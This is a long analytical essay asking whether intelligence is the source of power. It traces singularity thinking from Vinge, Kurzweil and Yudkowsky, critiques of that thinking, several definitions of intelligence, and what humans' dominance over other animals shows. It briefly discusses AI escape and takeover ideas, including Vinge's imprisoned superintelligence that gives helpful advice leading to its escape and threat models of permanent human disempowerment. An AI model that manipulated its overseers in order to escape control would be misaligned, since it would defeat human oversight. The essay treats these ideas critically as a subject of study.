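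O'Sullivan's account fits the General Problem Solver better than it fits the people involved. He says that early AI pioneers inherited RAND's outlook and gives Turing's test as an example, but Turing proposed the test in Manchester in 1950, years before Newell and Simon began their work. Simon had made his name by studying how officials make decisions, so he had hardly forgotten about institutions. He thought people rarely find the best answer and usually settle for one that is good enough, though he could still have hoped for better from machines.

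### Vinge's four routes

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave Good's explosion its popular name, the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He chose the name because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond that point. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

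Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might achieve it on their own, or large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Only the first route leaves people out, so the claim that intelligence brings power means something different in each case. In the last two, the new power would belong to particular people, and one of Vinge's readers warned him that this would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge thought that adding to human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from nothing. He guessed that a scientist with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If he was right, that ability had not given such scientists dominant power by 1993.

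He agreed with Good about the explosion but not that the machine would be docile. Such a machine would no more be our tool, he wrote, than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that locking it up would not help. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute for the jailers would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would surely think of helpful advice that also led to an escape. The argument is good if the jailers act on the advice, but it is much weaker if they only want proofs of theorems and check each one.

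Vinge admitted that speed has limits. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would probably not produce a single human insight, so he distinguished machines that merely think faster from machines that think in a better way. David Deutsch would say that no way of thinking is better than the one people already have. Vinge also thought his forecast might fail if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, since the hardware of 1992 might then be ten billion times too weak. Engineers might find that they could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and progress would level off. But if the Singularity was possible, he thought no law could prevent it, because any country that banned such machines would let another get them first.

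### Kurzweil's intelligent universe

Vinge wrote that he would have been more comfortable watching all this from a thousand years away. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was much more enthusiastic. In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) argued that intelligence would one day "trump cosmology". He gave the example of large asteroids, which hit the Earth every few tens of millions of years and have changed the course of evolution. Next time, he said, people will see the asteroid coming and destroy it. He thought intelligence would still be bound by the laws of physics, but could arrange matter so skilfully that those laws would produce whatever result it chose.

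He was right about asteroids in principle, since in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one and changed its orbit. His claim about the fate of the universe relied on extrapolation. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000. On that assumption, the first decade counts as 20 years, the second as 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the tenth, which is half of the total of 20,460. If the doubling stopped in 2050 and progress continued at the speed it had reached, the century would produce about 2,200 years of progress, roughly a ninth of the forecast.

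Kurzweil also plainly stated the claim that intelligence can solve every problem. As a boy he loved the Tom Swift Jr. books, in which a young inventor retreats to his basement laboratory and thinks of something that saves his friends or the human race. Kurzweil remained convinced that for every difficulty, including business problems and unhappy relationships, "there is an idea that can enable us to prevail", and that we can find it. He added that people then have to put the idea into practice.

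Ray Kurzweil's history of the universe ends with a stage called "The Universe Wakes Up", in which intelligence spreads out from the Earth and reorganises matter into computers. One of his headings reads "Why Intelligence Is More Powerful than Physics". In the prologue, though, he credits human success to both intelligence and thumbs. He also opens a section with I. J. Good's famous passage on the ultraintelligent machine, but ends the quotation just before Good's condition that the machine be docile.

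### How Yudkowsky came to fear it

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for MIRI uses a story about evolution to argue that intelligence is the source of all power. For hundreds of millions of years, predators grew sharper teeth and their prey grew thicker shells, and neither side won. Then humans appeared, with soft bodies, no claws, armour or venom, and fingers too weak to break a tree. An observer would have laughed at the idea that they might one day set off nuclear explosions. Yudkowsky then challenges readers to explain why an AI without a robot body could do nothing interesting over the internet.

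The story is a good reason not to assume that something is harmless because it has no obvious weapon. It is weaker evidence that intelligence was enough by itself, since the soft creatures also had hands, language and one another, and still took a very long time. Yudkowsky's examples of what one process might achieve include cures for disease, a trip to Mars and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. Of these, the proof requires the least besides thinking, while a trip to Mars still requires a rocket.

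In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky traces his belief in intelligence to his childhood. He recalls that when he doubted Judaism, his parents told him that experience mattered more than intelligence. He concluded that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. When he came across the idea of the Singularity in 1996, he knew at once that he would spend his life bringing it about. For a time he believed that even the speed of light would not limit a superintelligence, and that a mind so intelligent would have to be supremely moral.

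He later gave up both of these beliefs but still saw intelligence as "the lever that lifts worlds". His new position was more frightening than the old one, because he still expected a superintelligence to be powerful enough to solve our problems but no longer assumed that it would be good and would want to solve them.

### From mailing lists to companies

The early discussion involved a fairly small group. In September 1998, members of the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, spent two weeks debating Vinge's idea. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were both active on the list. Yudkowsky later co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI, and Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide public.

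Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had titled his doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*. The journalist Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021) how Legg and Demis Hassabis used the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who then put money into their company.

The evidence for OpenAI comes from its founders. In a Twitter post that O'Sullivan quotes, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book and warned that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He helped start OpenAI the next year. Sam Altman, another founder, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, although this was not what Yudkowsky had hoped to achieve.

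Anthropic's connection is less direct. Its founders had worked at OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, according to the company's announcement. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has often said that Yudkowsky's writing persuaded him that AI was dangerous. This is clearer evidence of how the idea reached Anthropic's funders than of how it reached its founders.

Fiction played some part too. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, note that Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos have all named Iain M. Banks as a favourite writer. In Banks's Culture novels, vastly intelligent and mostly kind machines run a society without money or want. The novelist Charles Stross, quoted in the same paper, thinks that Silicon Valley's billionaires are trying to make the science fiction of their childhoods come true.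 But a favourite novel is weak evidence of why somebody founded a company, since most people who read Banks never found one.

### Science fiction or institutions

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give fiction a larger role. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that today's debates about AI grew out of the science fiction of the 1990s, above all Vinge's, and that many of the people who built and funded modern AI "bought heavily into this mythology".

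Vinge was influential, but the story begins before him. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed piece on the Singularity to 1983. Good had already complained in 1965 that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed the subject, and Turing took the idea of machines in control from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to The New Republic's *The Prophet*, Kurzweil still quotes a book that Arthur C. Clarke published in 1962.

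In place of the myth, Farrell and Shalizi argue that most of the thinking that runs a modern society happens in institutions, which work by throwing information away. Their simplest example is a troop of macaques. The monkeys signal submission to one another, which gives the troop a rough shared ranking of who would win a fight, so no monkey has to remember every fight. Prices, official statistics and elections do something similar for millions of people. In their view, a large language model is another such summary, made from an enormous quantity of human writing, and it is a mistake to see it as an agent in the making. They suggest that the real Singularity began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution.

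The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025).

This is a good objection to picturing intelligence as something inside a single head. It is a weaker objection to the claim that intelligence is the source of power, because institutions that process information well have often become very powerful, although taxes and police also contributed to their power. A believer could also say that thousands of copies of an AI, dividing up the work, would be an institution too. The claim that language models are not agents is harder to defend now that companies use them for long tasks with little supervision.

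### Authority and eugenics

O'Sullivan is more suspicious, arguing that people gain authority by talking about superintelligence. Executives who warn that AI could end humanity, and say that only they are responsible enough to build it, make themselves seem indispensable. They also distract from workers whom algorithms already monitor and neighbourhoods polluted by data centres. As evidence of their real priorities, he cites OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days, after employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them.

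The episode shows that money and loyal staff beat the board's formal authority. It is weaker evidence about why people believe in superintelligence. Good had no company to promote, and Yudkowsky wants the companies to stop. O'Sullivan also cites an American executive order on AI to show that governments now concentrate on speculative dangers, but President Trump had revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before the essay came out. His account best explains why companies repeat the belief and why investors reward them for it.

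In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group together seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and the rationalist community around Yudkowsky, and trace them back to eugenics, which Francis Galton named. Some of the links are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later.

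Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, discusses their argument in an August 2026 essay for The Immanent Frame. She objects that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, so it is connected to too many things to single out AI. Yudkowsky's recollections are mixed evidence on this point. As a teenager he wanted to raise everyone's intelligence, including his own, which is very different from stopping people with low scores from having children. But like Galton, he thought intelligence was the thing most worth increasing.

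### The comparison with religion

Many critics have noticed that the Singularity sounds like the end of the world. The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the comparison in most detail, in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that writers such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec share a pattern with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, the present world is deeply unsatisfactory, a perfect one will soon replace it, and people will enter it in new and better bodies, which for Moravec are computers.

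Cegłowski concludes, more harshly, that the belief really is "a form of religion" (quoted in Bjarnason's *Superintelligence*, 2023). Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarises his comparison, in which the belief promises immortality and a God that people build for themselves. Cegłowski also called the risk from AI "string theory for computer programmers", because nobody could test it by experiment. That criticism was fairer in 2016 than it is now, because researchers now regularly test whether AI models cheat or evade monitoring.

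Critics can quote the believers' own religious language. Good expected people to build a "deus ex machina" in their own image. Vinge ended his paper with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it passes beyond our comprehension. Kurzweil wrote that he grew up with a religion of "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas".

But the resemblance may be too easy to find. The Social Science Research Council quotes a definition of millennialism as the belief in a coming transformation of society after which everything will be different. Someone in 1800 who correctly expected steam engines to transform society would have fit that definition fairly well.

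Torres calls the belief a "secular religion" to expose it as a fraud, a faith presented as science. Van Geuns thinks the label should prompt further inquiry, and she asks what such a faith does. She compares it with Galton's hope that eugenics would become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". She argues that believers in both cases describe the past as preparation for something that will now take over from it. Altman writes that society is itself a kind of advanced intelligence, for which earlier generations built the scaffolding. Van Geuns points out that this intelligence used to belong to everyone, whereas the new kind belongs to companies that rent it out by subscription. This raises a question about ownership that matters whether or not the believers are right.

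Defenders of the belief reply that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in an extremely dense state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it sounded like Genesis. In the 1960s astronomers detected radiation left over from the early universe, which supported the theory.

Cegłowski anticipates this reply. As (Roughly) Daily (2023) quotes him, a person can judge a strange argument from the inside, by its reasoning, or from the outside, by looking at the people who believe it. If strangers in robes came to the door with a clever proof that a spaceship was on its way, most people would reasonably shut the door without finding the error. This saves time, and a history of failed prophecies is a good reason to ask for strong evidence. But no one can work out from the robes or the failed prophecies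 how quickly the returns on designing better machines would shrink.

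## Definitions that build power into intelligence

To find out whether more intelligent machines would also gain more power, we first need to define intelligence. Some popular definitions already include power. If "fit" means "able to win races", then fit people win races by definition. In the same way, if "intelligent" means "able to get what one wants", then the claim that intelligence brings power is true by definition, and no fact about presidents, physicists or machines could count against it.

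### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known definition of this kind comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by DeepMind's Shane Legg and another AI researcher, Marcus Hutter. They looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. Anne Anastasi, for example, had described intelligence as the abilities people need for "survival and advancement within a particular culture". Legg and Hutter settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Without "in a wide range of environments", this would be an ordinary definition of power.

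They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which is anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program |
| μ | An environment, such as a game, which responds to the agent's actions and gives out rewards |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment |
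| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of that environment, which halves with every extra bit |
| Σ | An instruction to add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate |
| Υ(π) | The total, which is the agent's universal intelligence |

The weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

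Suppose there were only two environments, a game of guessing how two biased coins will land and a game of chess. Suppose also that one bit were enough to describe the coin game and three bits to describe chess (real descriptions would be far longer). Here are the rewards for two agents, a chess program and a simple learner that repeats whatever has brought it rewards before.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program | Simple learner |
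|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 3 | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The chess program scores 1/2 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 1.0, or 0.225. The learner scores 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1, or about 0.46, which is about twice as much, even though it plays chess very badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, can do only one thing, so Legg and Hutter likewise rank it below a very basic learning program.

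By this measure, a more intelligent agent gets more of what it wants on average because of how the score is calculated. But the average covers every possible environment, and people and machines act in only one. If the real world resembled the chess game, the chess program would do best despite its lower score.

Legg and Hutter give another example of how the intelligent choice can fail. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Whoever says yes gets the note, so a clever player soon learns to say yes every time. But the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because they define intelligence by what an agent could expect to work, not by what actually happens.

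The formula also limits how intelligent an agent can be, even though it favours the power claim. No agent can score above 1, because no environment gives a total reward of more than 1 and the weights add up to no more than 1. Hutter had already described the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. No real computer could run AIXI, and its score may be far above anything people could reach.

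The ranking depends heavily on the weights. If the two games counted equally, the chess program would score 0.6 and the learner 0.5, which reverses the order. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. In 2015 Hutter himself and Jan Leike proved that the ranking also depends on the computer language used to measure program length, and that an awkward choice can make almost any agent look brilliant or stupid. No procedure can calculate K exactly, and Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a usable test from the formula is not straightforward.

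### Yudkowsky's optimization power

In blog posts from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different measure, which he called optimization power. The calculation ranks every possible outcome by the agent's preferences and finds what share are at least as good as the one the agent got. Each halving of that share adds one bit. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent gets its fourth favourite, the share is 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256, which makes 8 bits.

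A king who orders a palace scores an enormous number of bits of optimization power by speaking one sentence, because the resulting arrangement of stone would almost never come about by chance. As a partial answer to such cases, Yudkowsky reserved the word "intelligence" for efficient optimization that works in many different fields, and he suggested dividing optimization power by the resources the agent used. The king's score then falls if the masons, the treasury and his subjects' obedience count as resources, but nobody has a common unit for measuring them.

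This correction makes the definition more sensible but less useful for proving the power claim. After the division, a hermit who gets a great deal out of a small garden could be more intelligent than the king, even though the king's army makes him more powerful.

### Stalin and the physicists

In a May 2026 post, Dwarkesh Patel recounts a conversation in which someone asked him what intelligence was. He said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and he writes that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

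If intelligence is instead defined as skill with abstractions, such as the ability to rotate shapes in one's head, then the most powerful people do not have the most of it. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes. He suspects that extreme power has even less to do with this kind of intelligence than with height, though he gives no figures.

The example of Stalin is a stronger objection to the one-line definition than to Legg and Hutter's formula. In the formula, the environment includes everything outside the agent, even armies, offices and other people's fear. Stalin's position as head of the Soviet state would be part of one favourable environment, and his score would also depend on how he did in all the others, such as a game of Go or life as a penniless stranger in Brazil. Legg and Hutter recognised that one kind of success can mislead, remarking that if the test were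 number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. But because offices are part of the environment, a high score does not show that the agent holds high office.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you, which is close to Hobbes's view of people united by consent. Trump, for example, is powerful because he heads a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong idea about power, because they were designed to reward strategic reasoning. Diplomacy is an odd example, since players win largely by gaining one another's trust. But in both games every player starts with a fair chance, and no one has political authority or wealth from outside the game to draw on.

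Stalin's rise supports Patel on authority, though less clearly on trust. In 1922 Lenin described Leon Trotsky as perhaps the most capable member of the party's central committee. But Stalin was general secretary and had a large say in who got which party job. By 1929 he had driven Trotsky out of the country, with the help of officials who owed him their positions. A believer can answer that Stalin needed great intelligence of another sort to see how useful such a dull office could be. Perhaps he did, but if the evidence for that intelligence is simply that he won, the believer is again using "intelligence" to mean power.

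*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to *AI as Normal Technology* that also responds to Patel, argues that the most powerful people do get as much intelligence as they can by hiring physicists, the only way open to them. On this view, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, since people also need courage and goals. A computer needs no courage, people will give it goals, and it could do its own hiring. But hiring takes money and a position that physicists are willing to work under, so the example is clearer evidence that powerful people acquire intelligence than that intelligent people acquire power.

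Patel does think intelligence matters a lot to groups. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he writes that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to its success, because clever people benefit those around them. This correlation is weak evidence that higher IQ makes countries more successful, since rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores. Many of the national averages also come from small or unrepresentative samples.

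His example of Richard Trevithick is better. Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many intelligent engineers like him and built a global empire, but other people held the power.

For the same reason, Patel expects automated firms to beat everyone else through ordinary competition and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world. One reader of *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* replied that this shouldn't reassure anybody, because an AI whose copies share memories is already a group. Such copies could give each other the cooperation that a human leader has to win from strangers, but they would still need people to obey them wherever people do the work.

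### Separating capability from power

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid Patel's difficulty by using the terms capability and power instead of intelligence. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, capability means roughly what a system can do, and power means "the ability to modify one's environment". They think power is what matters for how AI will affect the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think human power comes from technology more than from biology. People today differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In a sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology.

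*AI is Not Normal Technology* asks where the technology came from, if not from intelligence. The question is fair, because inventing technology such as the steam engine did take intelligence. But if human brains stayed much the same while human power grew enormously, something other than better brains must explain the growth.

Distinguishing capability from power separates the fear of AI into two steps. More capable systems gain more power, and powerful systems then escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. As they describe the debate, people who fear superintelligence think it is very hard to stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make sure that powerful systems have goals that match people's. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from gaining so much power.

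Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain why they think this is possible. Many of the limits on an AI's power, they write, "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. The words "should be" matter because people can remove these limits. For example, a rule that only a human official may approve a payment limits an AI only while people keep the rule. A company that gives an AI its banking passwords removes that limit without making the AI more intelligent.

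Narayanan discussed these ideas in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). According to the programme's description, he and Kapoor believe AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to have a road map for dealing with it. They took the same position in their 2025 essay, before a year and a half of rapid progress in AI.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also take a definitional shortcut when they write that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also improves the team. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in chess the human member of such a team can hardly do better than defer to the computer. The team then keeps up with the computer because the human has stopped contributing. Concluding from their claim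 that people will stay in charge also settles the question by definition, but with the opposite answer.

### Definitions that separate learning from winning

François Chollet's definition leaves power out. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. Suppose two players begin with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 50 matches and the other after five million. Chollet would call the first much more intelligent, although the two would now be evenly matched against each other. He argued that, with enough training data, engineers can make a system skilled at almost any particular task without making it very intelligent.

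Chollet also designed ARC, a test in which the solver must work out the rule behind a puzzle of coloured squares from a few examples. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, solved none of the puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved about three-quarters of the puzzles in one version of the test. This progress was remarkable, but it did not give o3 money, public office or followers.

Under Chollet's definition, evidence could refute the claim that intelligence is the source of all power. Someone who accepts the definition can still believe the claim because they think a fast learner will soon pick up whatever skills power requires. This is plausible for persuasion or negotiation, but less so for a reputation that other people take twenty years to grant.

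The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, keep goals in the definition but reject the single scale. They say a system has general intelligence to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. To turn this into one number, somebody would have to list every kind of task, decide how much each matters, and combine the results. Two equally reasonable methods might give the same system completely different scores. The coin game and the chess game are a small example, since the winner depended on the weights.

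Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. A system may therefore have great general ability despite making foolish errors, or lack it despite a high IQ score. They add that humans, too, succeed only in very particular surroundings. People would achieve few of their goals at the bottom of the sea, just as a language model would achieve nothing on a server in the desert with no electricity. By this account, a machine's success depends on its power supply as well as its intelligence.

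*AI is Not Normal Technology* takes the opposite view, that intelligence can have many dimensions and still allow a ranking, since the reader is obviously smarter than a mouse. Both views are right about some pairs of agents. A third agent that earned 0.95 in the coin game and 1.0 at chess would rank above both earlier agents under any positive weights for the two games. A machine that was better than people at practically everything would rank above them on any reasonable scale. But a machine that is better than people at proofs and worse at running a shop has no clear rank. To predict how much power it will get, people need to know which of its abilities bring power, and they can't learn that from its overall score.

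### An equal start

A good reply to Patel does not depend on a trick of definition. One reader of *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* asked whether Donald Trump would achieve his goals more effectively with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The idea is to see who does better when everything else is equal, including money, office, allies and luck. Legg and Hutter's formula makes a similar comparison by scoring every agent in the same environments.

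Put this way, the weakest version of the power claim, that intelligence helps, is very likely true. If two candidates had the same party, funds and charm, the one who was much quicker to understand what voters wanted would probably do better. Patel's examples show that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, but this does not refute the claim, because it is what one would expect if intelligence were one advantage among several.

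But people don't start equal, so an advantage doesn't determine who ends up in control. Ten more IQ points might well make Trump a more effective president, but a twin brother with the same ten extra points and no party, fame or votes would not be president.

An invented example shows how much the two claims can differ. Suppose that each of a million people has power equal to their intelligence plus all their other advantages. The two are unrelated, and the other advantages have three times the standard deviation of intelligence. Extra intelligence would then make anyone more powerful, but differences in intelligence would account for only a tenth of the variance in power, or 1²/(1² + 3²). On average, the most powerful person would have an IQ of about 123, and the most intelligent person about 173.

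A believer can reply that an AI might exceed the human range of intelligence by so much that its other handicaps would no longer matter. That would be correct in this imaginary world, where power is a sum and enough of one thing makes up for any shortage of another. But if power were intelligence multiplied by resources, an agent with no resources would have no power, however intelligent it became.

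Real power is probably somewhere between the two. A clever prisoner may talk a guard into opening the door, but being cleverer won't help much if no guard will listen. Comparing agents that start out equal can't show which picture is closer to the truth, because the more intelligent agent wins in both. That requires looking at cases where the more intelligent side started with less.

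## What human dominance over other animals shows

Humans are weaker and slower than many other animals and have poorer natural weapons, yet they now largely decide which large animals survive. This is the most common argument for the claim that intelligence is the source of all power. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, the fate of people would come to depend on machines more intelligent than they are. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that people will then have to keep power forever over systems far more powerful than themselves.

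The argument is attractive partly because nobody has to explain how the machines would win. No gorilla could have predicted rifles or logging roads. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell also uses chimpanzees to answer Kevin Kelly, who thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, Russell writes, but they survive "only because we deign to allow it". The memory result is doubtful, since people who practise the same task seem to do about as well. Russell is still right that a species can lose control of its future to another without being worse at everything.

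### Mice, leopards and a sample of one

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on an internet forum, adds that chimpanzees share their forests with leopards, which sometimes kill them, and show no sign of ruling over the leopards.

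If greater intelligence generally brought dominance, the cleverest animal in each forest should control the rest. Only humans control other animals in anything like this way, so the argument rests on a single case. The forum post suggests there may be a threshold somewhere between chimpanzees and people, and that crossing it mattered far more than being somewhat cleverer. The post leaves open whether there is another threshold above people.

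Carlsmith adds that human control over other species has limits. Mosquitoes still spread malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year. In 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to drive emus away from wheat farms and gave up after a few weeks. A believer can fairly reply that Australia could have wiped out its emus if it had tried harder, but the effort required is one of the things that limit power.

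Carlsmith's most important reservation about the comparison with chimpanzees is that they did nothing deliberate to shape human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build and use AI. He admits that this control may be inadequate. In 2022 he estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. So someone can find the comparison weak and still take the danger seriously.

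### A long time without dominance

For hundreds of thousands of years, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees, the writer David Chapman says in a passage from *Better without AI* quoted by a commenter on the forum post. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution and not because people were born more intelligent. The same is almost certainly true of the Industrial Revolution.

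Chapman dates the change too late. People reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and hunters probably helped to wipe out many large animals long before farming began. But *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time our ancestors were fairly scarce animals in Africa. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) likewise argues that humans' rise was gradual and recent, and that it owed as much to culture as to biology.

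A believer can reply that knowledge compounds, so we should expect human power to have stayed low for a long time before it grew. That is a good reply, but it makes the growth of knowledge the direct cause of human power. Human brains may have made that growth possible without being enough to produce power by themselves.

### Lost explorers

The main rival explanation of human dominance is cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what any one person could invent. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but argue that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one difficult place.

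The Inuit who lived on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic made their clothes from caribou they killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They sewed their boots with needles finer than the thread, so that the thread filled the holes and kept out water. There were no trees, so they burned seal fat in stone lamps with wicks of moss. Without springy wood for bows, they used driftwood, horn or antler. These materials resist squeezing better than stretching, so the Inuit lashed a web of sinew to the side of the bow that stretches.

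In 1846 ice trapped the British explorer Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island. His expedition had a large library and three years' food, but its men did not learn to live as the Inuit did. All 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd notes in *Culture* that Inuit had raised their children in the region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the local Netsilik people how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage sled dogs, and he and his crew survived.

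The comparison is a little unfair to Franklin, because Amundsen had only six companions. Even expert hunters might have failed to feed more than a hundred extra men. The Australian explorers Robert Burke and William Wills are a better example because their party was tiny by the end. In 1861 they starved beside Cooper Creek while eating plenty of nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people also ate. They probably did not know how to prepare it safely, and unprepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in.

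In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. For about forty years the survivors had none of these tools, so they could not hunt caribou or catch many of the fish in nearby streams. They remembered that the tools had existed but could not work out how to make them. Around 1862 some Inuit who knew how arrived from Baffin Island. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population began to grow.

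These people were as intelligent as their grandparents, needed the tools badly and knew they could be made. This is strong evidence that ordinary human intelligence is not enough. It is weaker evidence about much more intelligent minds, which might have rebuilt the kayak in a week.

### Pinker's cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a larger role. In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) argues that people can overcome another species' defences within a lifetime because they reason about causes and act together, whereas the predators in Yudkowsky's story need many generations. People can invent a trap, or a way to remove a plant's poison, before the other species has time to respond. Pinker follows the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore in calling this way of life the cognitive niche.

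One of his examples is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö, who live in the Amazon rainforest. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance and filled it with smoke from burning termite nests. They sealed the other exits and listened for movement underground. After they had dug several holes without success, one man tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it into the burrow and twirled it. The others heard the knot rattling, dug there, and found the armadillo.

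The trick with the vine looks like improvised reasoning, while the knowledge about insects and termite nests had probably been passed down through generations. Pinker says this too, and his theory includes language and cooperation as well as individual cleverness. Boyd and colleagues do not deny that people reason. The two sides disagree about how well people need to understand their tools to improve them.

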